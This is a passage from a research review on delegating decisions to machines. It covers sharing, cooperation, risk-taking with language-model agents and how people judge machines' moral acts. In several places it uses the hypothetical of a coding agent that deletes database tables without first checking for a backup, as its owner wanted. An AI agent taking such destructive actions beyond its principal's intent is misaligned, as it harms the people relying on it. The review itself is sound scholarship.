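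A negotiation experiment has the same problem. Ninety-six people tried to sell a consignment of phones to a stubborn buyer, whose offers the researchers had scripted. Some negotiated themselves, and others taught an agent by answering example offers. Only 23% of those with agents reached a deal, compared with 44% of those without. People with agents lowered their demands by 80 points on average, and people without them by 266, on a scale where the best possible deal was worth 760. De Melo and colleagues interpret this as greater concern for fairness in the face of an unfair buyer, but greed could also explain it. Of these experiments, only the first measures generosity towards another person.

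### Why deciding in advance can change the decision

The remaining experiment in the series, with 300 responders, tested whether the machine mattered. De Melo and colleagues added a third group who used no agent but stated in advance which offers they would accept, which economists call the strategy method.

| How people responded | Unfair offers accepted |
|---|---|
| Directly, when the offer arrived | 60% |
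| In advance, without an agent | 46% |
| In advance, by programming an agent | 45% |

Planning ahead without an agent had the same effect as programming one. So, at least for responders, the change seems to come from deciding in advance, and the machine has no detectable further effect.

The proposed explanation is that someone who has just been offered two tickets only has to compare two with none, and two is better. Someone who decides in advance has no tickets within reach yet and must give consistent answers to every offer from 0 to 20. A general rule such as "refuse anything far below half" helps her set a minimum. An engineer is in a similar position when she writes a rule on a quiet morning that her agent must check for a backup before deleting any table. At six in the evening, with one table left to delete, she might skip the check herself.

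A larger study by the same three researchers suggests that the effect extends to cooperation. According to the Army Research Laboratory's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making* (2019), 1,225 volunteers faced a social dilemma, in which each person's interest conflicts with the group's. They programmed autonomous vehicles to act more cooperatively than they did when driving themselves. The effect also appeared in an abstract version of the dilemma. The researchers attribute it to short-term selfish rewards becoming less salient when people program ahead. Gratch said the team had expected people to become more selfish, because earlier work on human intermediaries had suggested this.

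The explanation doesn't fit all the evidence, however. Proposers who programmed an agent entered a single offer, so they had no list of cases to keep consistent, yet their offers still rose. In the die-roll experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people who wrote rules also decided in advance for every case, yet they cheated more than people who reported for themselves. Deciding in advance may encourage people to follow a general rule, but that rule can be dishonest, such as "always report a six".

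### Groups facing a shared loss

In the collective-risk dilemma, everyone can lose together, whereas in bargaining one person's gain is usually another's loss. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) uses a version in which six players start with 40 units each and put 0, 2 or 4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account reaches 120, they keep what they have left. Otherwise, there is a 90% chance that they all lose everything.

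A fair share is 20 units. If the other five players pay theirs, the account reaches 100. The sixth player then keeps 20 for certain if she pays her share too. If she pays nothing, the group fails and she has a 10% chance of keeping 40, which is worth 4 on average. Even a purely selfish player should therefore pay if she trusts the others to, so success in this game depends on coordination at least as much as on generosity.

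Some participants chose among five ready-made agents, labelled only with letters. Three each paid a fixed amount every round. The fourth paid only if the other players had paid a total of at least 10 units in the previous round, and the fifth only if they had paid 10 or less. Other participants programmed their own agent by setting its first payment, a threshold, and its payments when the other players' total was above, at or below that threshold. Only 8% of these participants programmed an agent that never paid.

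Eight of the 12 groups that played for themselves succeeded, compared with 13 of the 15 groups with ready-made agents and 7 of the 8 with custom agents. These samples are small. If delegation made no difference, a gap at least this large between the 12 groups without agents and the 23 with them would still appear by chance about one time in five. The groups without agents also came from an earlier experiment. *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, reports that COVID-19 prevented further sessions with custom agents.

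Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that an agent works as a commitment device, holding people to a plan they might later abandon. A player who sees others contributing nothing may feel betrayed and stop contributing. An agent keeps following its instructions, which its owner cannot change during the game. This advantage is separate from that of choosing a better rule. The researchers also grouped three people with three agents taken from successful groups. These mixed groups succeeded 11 times out of 16, about as often as all-human groups, which fits the idea that the benefit comes from committing oneself in advance and not from playing alongside cooperative agents.

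The same research group later ran a much larger test, reported in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025), with 460 people in groups of four and a target of 80 coins. A group that missed the target had a 50% chance of losing everything, lower than in the earlier study. A player who pays a fair share keeps 20 coins if the group succeeds, and one who pays nothing into a failing group keeps 40 half the time, an average of 20. Groups could therefore give up on the target without expecting to end up worse off.

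The researchers also varied how many amounts people could choose from each round. Groups that delegated contributed more than groups that played for themselves when there were three options (0, 2 or 4 coins), but not when there were five (0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 coins). With five options, only about half of the delegating groups reached the target, compared with 91% of groups that played for themselves. Across both versions, 42 of 71 delegating groups reached the target in their first game, compared with 37 of 44 groups that played for themselves.

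Members of the delegating groups paid something in more rounds than people who played for themselves, whichever set of options they had, so their low success rate does not mean that they cared less. Some groups overshot the target and others fell just short, and nobody could correct an agent during the game. People playing for themselves could see when the account was a few coins short and make up the difference.

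After the first game, the researchers ran a second, unannounced game and let the delegating players reprogram their agents. Delegators whose group had failed raised their contributions substantially. Groups that had failed without agents contributed less in the second game than groups that had succeeded, though only seven groups without agents had failed. So delegators still chose to cooperate when they could revise their choices, which counts against the idea that agents help only by holding people to their earlier decisions.

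### Opposite effects within one research programme

A preregistered programme by Inês Terrucha and Nils Köbis, planned for 3,200 participants, is the most direct attempt to find out when delegation helps. Its first results come from a conference report by RC Trust (2026), the research centre where Terrucha works, rather than a full paper. Participants decided for themselves, had to delegate to an AI, or chose whether to delegate. Those who delegated wrote rules, set goals, selected training data or wrote prompts for a language model, depending on the type of agent.

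Delegation increased prosocial choices in the dictator game but reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the snowdrift game. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck in the snow, and each would prefer that the other dig but would rather dig alone than stay stuck. RC Trust reports the direction of these effects but not their size.

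The first result conflicts with Tontrup and Sprigman's finding that ChatGPT users gave less in the same game, and the others conflict with the autonomous-vehicle study. But De Melo and colleagues had already noted that Brandts and Charness found no effect of deciding in advance in the prisoner's dilemma or in chicken, which has the same structure as the snowdrift game. Planning ahead may therefore have no benefit in two of the three games in which cooperation fell.

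That would explain why cooperation did not rise, but not why it fell. It may have fallen because players in the other three games, unlike a dictator, have to guess what others will do. Suppose a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter and a hare is worth 2. A hunter who thinks there is a 60% chance her partner will join her expects 2.4 from the stag and should go after it. If she lowers that estimate to 40% because a program now acts for her partner, she expects 1.6 and should take the hare, even though her standards haven't changed.

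There is some evidence that people expect less of machines and treat them worse. In the collective-risk experiment, most people in mixed groups that failed thought the humans had contributed more than the agents, although the agents had contributed very slightly more. In the first bargaining experiment, people offered 7.27 tickets to human responders and 6.34 to agents representing someone else, a difference of 0.93. Using an agent to make the offer raised it by 0.83 tickets, so the two effects roughly cancel out if both sides delegate. Whether this explains the new results depends on whether participants believed their partners were also delegating.

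RC Trust also reports that in all four games people were more likely to delegate again if delegating had earned them more than playing for themselves, and less likely if it had not. This fits a calculation about earnings better than a settled liking for machines, so people who choose to delegate may increasingly be those who have found it profitable.

### How the designs differ

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) still lists as an open question whether delegating to AI makes people more or less cooperative and honest. Four features of the experiments could help explain the conflicting results.

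| Study | Decided in advance? | How people instructed the machine | Voluntary? | Who stood to lose | Change with delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tontrup and Sprigman | One decision on the spot | ChatGPT carried out the transfer | Yes | One recipient | Users gave less |
| De Melo and colleagues (2018) | Yes | Exact offers and answers, or examples | No | One bargaining partner | Higher offers, more rejections |
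| Fernández Domingos and colleagues | Yes, for ten rounds | Chose an agent or set its rules | No | The whole group | More groups succeeded |
| Terrucha and colleagues | Yes, for ten rounds | Set its rules | No | The whole group | Higher contributions with three options, fewer successes with five |
| Terrucha and Köbis | Yes | Rules, goals, training data or prompts | Both versions | A recipient or partner | More giving, less cooperation |
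| Köbis and colleagues, die rolls | Yes | Rules, training data, a dial or text | Both versions | The researchers | More cheating |

The strategy-method experiment directly varied when people decided, and this had a clear effect on responders. Timing could help explain why the bargaining results differ from Tontrup and Sprigman's. It can't be the whole explanation, because people also gave instructions in advance in the die-roll experiments and in the games where cooperation fell.

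The die-roll experiments varied the form of instruction directly and found a very large effect on honesty. The evidence on sharing is thinner. Ready-made and custom agents did about equally well in the collective-risk dilemma, but there were too few groups to detect anything except a huge difference. In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) varied a related factor, how much one person's choices counted in training an algorithm, and found that people chose more selfishly when their own choices counted for less. Vague control might therefore reduce generosity as it reduces honesty. Breaking down Terrucha and Köbis's results by type of agent would show whether it does.

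The two dictator games most likely gave contradictory results because the people in Tontrup and Sprigman's study chose to involve ChatGPT. But in the die-roll experiments, people who chose to delegate cheated about as often as people who had to. Terrucha and Köbis included both voluntary and required delegation, so they can test directly whether having the choice affects sharing, but the conference report does not compare the two.

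None of these experiments changed how visible the victim was while keeping the rest of the game the same. Visibility might explain why people cheat on die rolls through a machine but give more to a recipient through one. It doesn't explain the two dictator games well, because a recipient stood to lose in both, yet the results went in opposite directions.

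## How much risk people accept from a machine acting for them

In most of the experiments on cheating and sharing, a participant's selfishness hurt someone else. With risk, the principal often bears the loss herself, as when an agent invests her savings badly, so she has less use for an excuse. She may still treat a machine's risks differently from her own. She might choose riskier options when something else acts for her, the machine might take more or less risk than she wants, or she might refuse to use it until it is far safer than she is. Researchers have mostly studied these possibilities separately, and their findings are mixed.

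### Taking risks on someone else's behalf

In most experiments on risk and delegation, participants act as the delegate, choosing between gambles, investments or treatments for another person. Researchers then compare these choices with the ones people make for themselves. Polman and Wu's meta-analysis, *Decision making for others involving risk* (2020), found that people take slightly more risk for others on average (d = 0.10, or a tenth of a standard deviation). If risk-taking follows a bell curve, a random person choosing for someone else takes more risk than a random person choosing for herself about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

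Other reviews disagree even about the direction of the effect. *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019) pooled 78 effects from 7,576 participants and found no overall difference between choices people made for themselves and for others. Pavel Atanasov's review of 28 effects, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people* (2021), found that people were slightly more cautious when choosing for others (d = 0.15).

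Differences between kinds of decisions partly cancel out in the averages. Batteux and colleagues found that people take more social risks for others than for themselves, but fewer medical ones. With money, people usually play safe when they stand to gain and gamble when they stand to lose, and both tendencies were weaker when they chose for someone else. This fits the theory that emotion drives much of people's attitude to risk, and that the emotion fades when another person will live with the result.

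The evidence on losses is more mixed than the theory suggests. *Deciding for Others Reduces Loss Aversion* reports a large experiment in which randomly selected Danes took more risk for others than for themselves when losses were possible, but made the same choices for both when they weren't. Atanasov's review, by contrast, found that people were more cautious for others when losses were possible (d = 0.33), with no significant difference when they weren't. Accountability may explain some of this disagreement. Batteux and colleagues describe an investment experiment by Pollmann, Potters and Trautmann in which people took more risk for others, but the difference disappeared when the researchers held them accountable.

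Newer studies haven't settled the matter. In *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing*, Mayiwar (2025) gave 1,337 Norwegian financial advisers, managers and other employees hypothetical choices about pensions, layoffs and salaries. Their choices for themselves and for others did not differ consistently. The smallest effects his four experiments could reliably detect were about 0.25 to 0.39, so they can't rule out a difference as small as 0.10. But they are evidence against the differences of 0.66 to 0.78 that Polman and Wu found in similar high-stakes scenarios.

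Agranov, Echenique and Saito (2026), in *I Choose For You*, point out that participants in the usual design lose nothing by choosing carelessly for a stranger. In their own experiment, they first found a sure payment and a lottery that a participant valued equally for herself. Then they measured how much of her own money she would forgo to give another person the sure payment, and how much to give that person the lottery. If she would forgo more for the sure payment, she is more risk-averse for the other person than for herself. This was the most common pattern, and the usual method underestimated how common it was.

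These findings about choosing for strangers apply only loosely to people who use a machine. Someone who chooses for a stranger doesn't bear the outcome, but someone who delegates her own gamble to a machine still does, so there is no reason to expect her fear of losing to fade in the same way.

### When something else places the bet

Research on the sense of control comes closer to the position of someone who delegates, since the person who bets also wins or loses. In three experiments, participants bet 13 to 15% more on options they had chosen than on options assigned to them at random. If choosing makes people bet more, they should accept less risk when a machine chooses for them.

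Control usually comes with predictability, which may matter more to how much risk people take. *Sense of Agency and Risk-Taking* (Imaizumi, 2026) reports experiments in which a delay between an action and its outcome made people feel less certain and take less risk, although they felt just as much in control. If predictability does matter more, an agent that behaves predictably might not make the person it acts for any more cautious.

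Few experiments compare people's own gambles with gambles they delegate to a machine. One of the closest is *Delegation Decisions in Finance* (Holzmeister, Holmén and colleagues, 2020), which recruited 550 members of the Swedish public. Participants made 25 investment decisions, rated the risk they had taken from 1 to 4, and could then replace their decisions with those of an algorithm or a finance professional. Those who delegated had rated their own decisions at 2.58 on average, and asked for an average risk level of 2.84 on the same scale.

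An example that Holzmeister and colleagues use to explain their algorithm shows roughly what that gap means. Suppose each krona in asset A pays 2.40 kronor if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, while each krona in asset B pays nothing on heads and 0.80 on tails. The algorithm would divide a stake of 100 kronor as follows:

| Risk level | Share in A | Payment on heads | Payment on tails | Average payment |
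|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 60 kronor | 60 kronor | 60 kronor |
| 2 | 50% | 120 kronor | 40 kronor | 80 kronor |
| 3 | 75% | 180 kronor | 20 kronor | 100 kronor |
| 4 | 100% | 240 kronor | 0 kronor | 120 kronor |

In this example, an increase of 0.26 levels raises the average payment by about 5 kronor and moves each possible payment about 10 kronor further from the average, which is a modest increase in risk.

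The result supports the idea that people take more risk through a delegate, but it has several weaknesses. The average covers all 148 people who delegated, fewer than half of them to the algorithm, so it doesn't show whether the machine made a difference. Participants rated their own past risk from memory and may have underestimated it. People who kept making their own decisions never stated a risk level. The payments came on top of the original 100 kronor, so nobody could end up with less than that.

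Freer, Friedman and Weidenholzer (2026), in *Motives for Delegating Financial Decisions*, found no sign that people delegate in order to take more risk. About 800 investors could hand a choice to one of five earlier participants. In the simplest task, the two lotteries were identical except that heads and tails were swapped, so the choice could not affect anyone's risk. If people delegated to feel safer about taking risks, they should have delegated more often when the lotteries differed in risk, but they did not. The risk tolerance of the delegates they chose also did not correlate with their own.

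People can still end up with more risk without asking for it. When Freer and colleagues showed the delegates' past earnings but no rating of their skill, over 90% of those who delegated chose a high earner. Low-risk delegates were about twice as popular when past earnings were hidden. In a simple gamble, the top earners are often people who took big risks and got lucky. Someone who picks an investment program by last year's returns could make the same mistake.

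TWI Kreuzlingen's *Trust in interactions with AI systems* summarizes a lottery experiment in which people could delegate their choices to an algorithm. Most people readily delegated to one that maximized expected value, or average payment. Such an algorithm ignores risk, so it would take a 50% chance of $21 over a certain $10. Noticeably fewer people delegated to an algorithm that tried to imitate their earlier choices while avoiding clear mistakes. If these participants were as risk-averse as most people are in lottery experiments, many of them let a machine accept gambles they would have turned down themselves. They may have wanted the extra risk, or they may have found an algorithm that maximized the average payment easier to trust than one that tried to imitate them.

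A machine that knows the attitude to risk of the person it acts for can help her get closer to what she wants. Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2023) ran a ten-week investment experiment, reported in *On the benefits of robo-advice in financial markets*. They found that robo-advisers, programs that recommend or make investments, helped people avoid mistakes and hold portfolios much closer to the ones that suited them best. A language model usually has to learn its user's attitude to risk from what the user writes.

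### Telling an agent how much risk to take

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested how well people can convey their risk preferences to a language model. Their 267 American participants chose between two lotteries 13 times, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. Later they made 13 new choices themselves. The researchers gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 a participant's earlier choices and another copy the participant's instructions, then counted how often each copy's picks matched the participant's new choices.

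| What the agent received | Matches with the person's new choices |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two of her easy choices | 68% |
| Her written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from her 13 choices | 73% |
| Her 13 choices | 74% |

An agent that knew nothing about the person matched 65% of her choices. Giving it her written instructions raised that by six percentage points, and giving it 13 of her choices raised it by nine. Two choices were enough to equal the written instructions if they came from the harder problems. A standard economic model that used the same 13 choices reached 75%, so the agent missed little of the information in them.

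Claude's written instructions worked almost as well as the participants' choices, so people's preferences could mostly be put into words. The participants' own instructions averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for Claude's. Participants used the words "highest" and "chance" far more often, while Claude wrote more about expected value. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the agent, choices again worked better than written instructions, but GPT-5.4's instructions were no better than the participants' own.

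A sincere instruction can go wrong. For example, a woman might tell her agent to "be careful". The probabilities below come from one of Ellis and Huang's sets of lotteries, but the prizes are invented.

| Safer option | Riskier option | What she would choose | What a careful agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 for certain | 80% chance of $40 | $30 for certain | $30 for certain |
| 25% chance of $30 | 20% chance of $40 | 20% chance of $40 | 25% chance of $30 |

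She wants to avoid leaving with nothing in the first choice, but in the second she will probably leave with nothing anyway. Since a 20% chance feels much like 25%, she goes for the larger prize. Her agent instead takes the $30 lottery because it has the better chance of paying and the smaller spread of outcomes.

A cleverer agent that treated her caution as a consistent attitude would make the same mistake. Let $u$ be the value she places on a sum of money, with $u(0) = 0$. Her first choice implies

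$$u(30) > 0.8\,u(40).$$

Multiplying both sides by 0.25 gives

$$0.25\,u(30) > 0.2\,u(40),$$

which says that she should prefer the 25% chance of $30. Many people break this rule, a pattern that economists call the common ratio effect. Telling the agent to maximize her average winnings would not help either. It would then get the second choice right, because $8 on average beats $7.50, but it would get the first wrong, because $32 beats $30. An agent that had seen her make both kinds of choice could learn where her caution stops.

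Three quarters of the participants showed this effect or a related one at least once. Each additional instance lowered the match rate by 4.1 points for agents given written instructions and by 2.6 points for agents given past choices. The two kinds of agent did about equally well for people who showed none of these effects. Giving an agent past choices instead of written instructions therefore helps most when a person's attitude to risk is hard to summarize.

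People often don't know which agent would choose more accurately for them. When Ellis and Huang asked participants which agent should act for them, 56% of those for whom it mattered picked the more accurate one, which is not significantly better than chance. The model also affects how closely an agent follows instructions. When past choices and written instructions pointed to different lotteries, an agent given both followed the instructions 67% of the time if it was Claude and 49% if it was GPT-5.4.

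A match rate counts a lottery that was too safe and one that was too risky as the same error, so these figures do not show that agents take more risk than their principals want. Language models may even be cautious by default. In auction experiments, *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) compared the reserve prices (the lowest a seller will accept) that models set under different instructions. Models told to be risk-averse set almost the same prices as models given no instructions about risk, while models told to seek risk set higher ones.

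Human delegates have trouble with such instructions too. The finance professionals in the Swedish experiment invested for clients who had asked for a risk level from 1 to 4. On average they came close to the request, but their portfolios for different levels overlapped considerably, so clients who wanted different amounts of risk could end up with similar investments. Holzmeister and colleagues' algorithm avoided this because each level had a fixed meaning. An engineer who tells a coding agent to be careful gives it no such scale. She may want it to check for a backup first, but it may just delete fewer tables.

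### How safe a self-driving car has to be

The most direct evidence that people are strict with machines comes from self-driving cars. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk, with some judging self-driving vehicles and others judging human-driven ones. For the same share of people to tolerate them, self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones, preventing 75 to 80% of the deaths that human drivers would cause. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than the current traffic risk.

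Those respondents compared machines with human drivers in general. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, also considered how people rate their own driving. In three studies with 4,566 participants, people wanted more safety from a self-driving car than from a human driving them. They also overestimated how safely they drove, and the safer they thought they were, the more safety they wanted from the car.

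The second finding follows from arithmetic. Suppose a driver thinks she is $k$ times as safe as the average driver, and a self-driving car is $m$ times as safe as the average driver. She will expect the car to make her safer only if $m > k$. If $k$ is 3, she will turn down a car that is twice as safe as the average driver, even though it would halve her risk if she is actually average.

In Inverse's *Who's afraid of driverless cars*, Bonnefon explains how drivers overrating their own skill could shrink the market for driverless cars. If only 2% of drivers think they are worse than average, only 2% will want a car that is slightly better than average. The rest expect to be safer driving themselves, though many are wrong.

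Such a driver may seem to hold the car to a stricter standard than herself, but she could be applying the same standard to both. She wants whoever drives to be at least as safe as she is, and she overestimates how safely she drives. The engineer who deletes tables could make the same mistake if she remembers always checking for a backup but actually skips the check one time in five. She would then unintentionally demand more care from an agent than she takes herself. Better records of her own conduct would correct that mistake but would do little to change a real difference in standards.

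Overconfidence can't explain why passengers want more safety from a machine than from a human driver, because they aren't driving in either case. Shariff and colleagues attribute this preference to algorithm aversion. The two biases multiply, so if a driver thinks she is twice as safe as average and wants a machine to be twice as safe as the person it replaces, she will wait for a car four times as safe as the average driver. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show that two fairly ordinary biases can produce a demand as large as the one Liu and colleagues found.

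Shariff and colleagues found both biases hard to overcome and warned that they could delay the use of cars that would save lives. But these are survey answers, and people may accept a less safe car in practice if it is cheap and convenient. The answers also concern safety before a crash, not whom people blame after one.

### Algorithm aversion and the wish to keep control

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015. In their experiments, people could earn money by relying on either a statistical model's forecasts or human forecasts, often their own. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. People lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who had made the same mistake. When the alternative was their own forecasts, the choice was close to the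 comparison in the title question, and the results suggest that people held the machine to a stricter standard.

Later experiments confirm that people often turn down useful algorithms. In *Algorithm Aversion as an obstacle in the establishment of robo advisors*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2022) offered participants a robo-adviser that always made the investment with the highest expected payment, but participants used it in only about 40% of cases. They could not choose a human delegate instead, so they may have distrusted the algorithm, or they may not have wanted to delegate the decision to anyone.

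Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025), in *Delegating in the Age of AI*, asked the same people how willing they were to delegate hiring and forecasting tasks to an AI and to a human, to separate distrust of algorithms from a general reluctance to delegate. Participants delegated too little to both, even after learning that both performed better than they did, but were more willing to delegate to the AI. They conclude that what looks like distrust of algorithms may largely be a general wish to keep control.

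Other comparisons with human delegates also favour the machine. In the Swedish investment experiment, 38% of people delegated to the algorithm, 26% to a professional who earned the same payoff as the client, and 17% to a professional on a fixed fee. *Ruled by robots* (2024) reports that over 60% of participants preferred an algorithm to a person to decide how to redistribute money. They still rated humans' decisions more favourably.

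People seem to care most about control when it would pass to a particular person. In *Delegating decisions to a lottery can reduce preference for control*, Estache, Foucart and Georgalos (2025) let participants choose whether their pay would depend on their own answer to a task or on a partner's. Participants preferred their own answer to the partner's, but not to a lottery that picked one of the two answers at random. People may likewise find a machine easier to accept than a person because no other individual takes charge, but the experiment did not include a machine.

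People don't always want to keep control. About half of the investors in Freer and colleagues' study paid a fee to delegate a choice between two identical lotteries, even though they could gain nothing from it. The researchers think many of them wanted to avoid the decision or have someone else to blame. Participants could also choose their delegate from a panel of five, so they may still have felt in charge.

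If people dislike giving up control to anyone, they will ask for extra safety or better performance in return, which will look like a stricter standard for machines. One way to test this is to let people keep some control. In *Trade-offs in the design of financial algorithms*, Gaudeul and Giannetti ran a three-week artificial stock market and then offered investors a trading algorithm. Few adopted it, but they were more likely to if they could override its decisions. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) describes earlier research in which people strongly preferred machines that assist them to machines with full control, and trust was the factor most closely related to how much they wanted to delegate.

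## How the same act is judged when a machine does it

People who want a self-driving car to be several times safer than a human driver set that standard before anything happens. They may apply a different standard after they learn what the machine did. To test this, researchers usually tell one group that a person did something and another that a machine did the same thing, then compare the ratings. Observers tend to judge machines more harshly than people for dividing money or injuring someone, but less harshly for discriminating.

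### Splitting £10 on someone's behalf

Niszczota and Antoniou's experiments come closest to this report's question because they compare a person's own decision with the same decision delegated to a language model. Raters earned a bonus for predicting the most common answer on a four-point scale scored from −1 to 1.

The equal split had the highest average rating in both groups, although the researchers had expected the most appropriate split to be more generous when a model made it. But raters gave the model lower marks than the person for eight of the eleven splits, from giving the recipient nothing to giving her £7. The largest gap was 0.21, for giving £4. One step on the scale is 0.67, so a gap that size would appear if about three in ten raters marked the model one step lower.

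In the second experiment, 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it is to refuse each offer in the ultimatum game. One group judged a person who refused another person's offer, a second judged a language model that refused on a person's behalf, and a third judged a person who refused a model's offer. The table shows how much the average rating changed in both experiments when a model took one of the roles.

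| Share offered, out of 10 | Model makes the split | Model refuses a person's offer | Person refuses a model's offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 |
| 2 | −0.17 | −0.09 | −0.04 |
| 4 | −0.21 | +0.02 | +0.08 |
| 5 | −0.20 | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| 6 | −0.12 | +0.05 | +0.12 |
| 8 | −0.06 | +0.02 | +0.15 |
| 10 | +0.07 | −0.01 | +0.17 |

No difference in the third column is statistically significant, so raters seem to have found a model's refusal about as acceptable as a person's. Niszczota and Antoniou had instead expected people to object when a machine enforced fairness against a human. Raters also thought it no more acceptable to refuse a stingy offer from a model than one from a person.

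Raters, however, found it more appropriate to refuse generous offers of 6 or more out of 10 when they came from a model than when they came from a person. The researchers' explanation is that a model shouldn't be too generous with its principal's money. An agent that offers 8 leaves only 2 for the person it acts for, whereas someone who gives away her own money may be foolish but hasn't failed anyone who relied on her.

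The rating of the equal split fell by 0.20 when a model made the split, which is harder to explain because the recipient still got half. Selfishness can't be the reason, so raters must have disliked something else about the arrangement.

People may dislike a machine making a moral decision at all. Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, asked about 240 people in the United States and Canada who should make life-and-death decisions on the road. On a five-point scale, average approval was 4.33 for a human driver and 2.80 for a computer program, a very large difference (d = 1.60). Further studies found the same aversion in parole, medicine and the military, and it remained when participants learned that the machine's decision had turned out well.

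But a general aversion of this kind should lower the model's rating for every split. Raters gave the model and the person similar marks for giving away £8 or more, and they did not clearly object to a model refusing an offer. The aversion can therefore explain only part of the result.

Raters may also have objected to delegation itself, thinking that anyone dividing money with a stranger ought to do it personally. The experiment didn't test this, because the person in the comparison group made the decision herself and no group judged someone who had left it to another person. The results show that observers apply a slightly stricter standard to a decision delegated to a language model, but not how much of the difference is due to the model.

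### When a machine hurts someone

Most of the evidence on physical harm comes from studies of driverless cars. In *Road Rage Against the Machine*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 259 people in China a story about a supermarket's delivery vehicle. Another vehicle suddenly changes lanes, the delivery vehicle swerves to avoid it and loses control, and a pedestrian on the pavement dies. Half the participants read that a person was driving, and the other half read that the vehicle drove itself.

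On a ten-point scale, participants gave the human driver 5.24 for blame and the machine 6.73 (d = 0.59). If ratings follow a bell curve, a random person judging the machine would assign more blame than one judging the driver about 66% of the time. The gap was smaller when participants rated how far each had caused the death (6.08 for the driver and 6.82 for the machine).

Chu and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Liu and Du (2022), in which 325 people read about a fatal crash in a semi-automated car, caused by the human driver in one version and by the automated system in the other. The machine again received more blame, but only slightly more (7.92 against 7.42). The gap may be smaller here because a driver who causes a crash has less of an excuse than one who swerves because of someone else's mistake.

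In both experiments, participants rated "the driver" in the human version but rated the automated driving system and its manufacturer together in the machine version. A participant might therefore blame the company for selling a faulty car without holding the car to a stricter standard than a driver. Separate evidence is needed on how observers divide blame between a machine and the people behind it.

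Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021), in *How Humans Judge Machines*, avoided that problem by asking about the car alone. They gave about 5,900 Americans dozens of stories, with 150 to 200 people reading each version. In four of them, a vehicle hits a pedestrian or a dog, either because the victim runs into the road or because the vehicle swerves to avoid a falling tree. Participants rated the driverless car's action as more harmful and less morally right than the human driver's. The difference in harm ratings was small in most of the stories and largest when the vehicle swerved to avoid the tree and injured a pedestrian.

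Another of their stories compares how people judge the same decision when it succeeds and when it fails. A tsunami is approaching a town of 10,000 people, and either a politician or an algorithm must choose between two plans. One is certain to save half the town. The other is to try to evacuate everybody, with a 50% chance of success. Participants judged the politician more favourably than the algorithm when the evacuation succeeded, and much more favourably when it failed. They judged the two about equally for choosing the certain plan.

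People seem to give a human, such as a politician, credit for trying to save everyone, whether or not it works. They seem to give an algorithm little or no credit for the same gamble, which they may see as a malfunction rather than as bravery.

Chu and colleagues consider whether harsher blame for machines is justified. People may have good reason to be sceptical of an unfamiliar technology, to expect more of it than of a person with human limits, or to put pressure on its makers to improve it. The second reason complicates the comparison, because two acts can look identical even though one actor could have avoided the act more easily. If a coding agent can check for a backup in two seconds and never gets tired, an engineer could reasonably blame it for skipping the check more than they would blame a colleague.

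### Sacrificing one person to save others

Observers sometimes seem to want a machine to follow a different rule from a person, so "looser" and "stricter" don't describe the difference well. Malle, Scheutz and colleagues tested this in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many* (2015), using two online experiments with 316 participants in total. In their story, a train carrying four miners has lost its brakes and is about to crash. A repairman, or an advanced repair robot, can switch it onto a side track, where it will kill one miner working there.

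Participants more strongly expected the robot than the repairman to sacrifice the one miner, and they blamed the robot more if it let the four die. People might therefore have seemed lenient with robots in a study that asked only about switching the train, and strict in one that asked only about doing nothing.

Later results are less clear. Hidalgo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 people and found a difference in the same direction, but it was too small to be statistically significant. They got a stronger effect when the person on the side track was a relative of whoever controlled the switch.

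Experiments with Chinese students had different results. In *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents*, Hedrih (2023) reports that 195 students who judged a similar trolley case rated the AI's decision as less moral than the human's and blamed the AI more, whether it acted or not. Another 194 students judged a case in which saving five people required pushing someone off a footbridge, and they judged the AI and the human alike. A third experiment, with 236 students, found no overall difference in how wrong the AI's and the human's acts seemed, but participants blamed the AI more for acting in the trolley case.

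People also judge a robot by whom it saves, not only by how many. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 participants, about a rescue in which doing nothing was not an option. Participants judged a robot more positively when it rescued one innocent victim than when it rescued two people who were to blame for the accident.

### Discrimination by an algorithm

Observers judge discrimination more harshly when a human does it than when a machine does. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, ran eight studies on sexism in hiring, with samples that included American internet users, a cross-section of the British public and employees of Norwegian technology firms. They based their scenario on a program Amazon developed to screen job applicants, which marked down people whose CVs mentioned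 women's colleges or included phrases such as "women's chess club captain".

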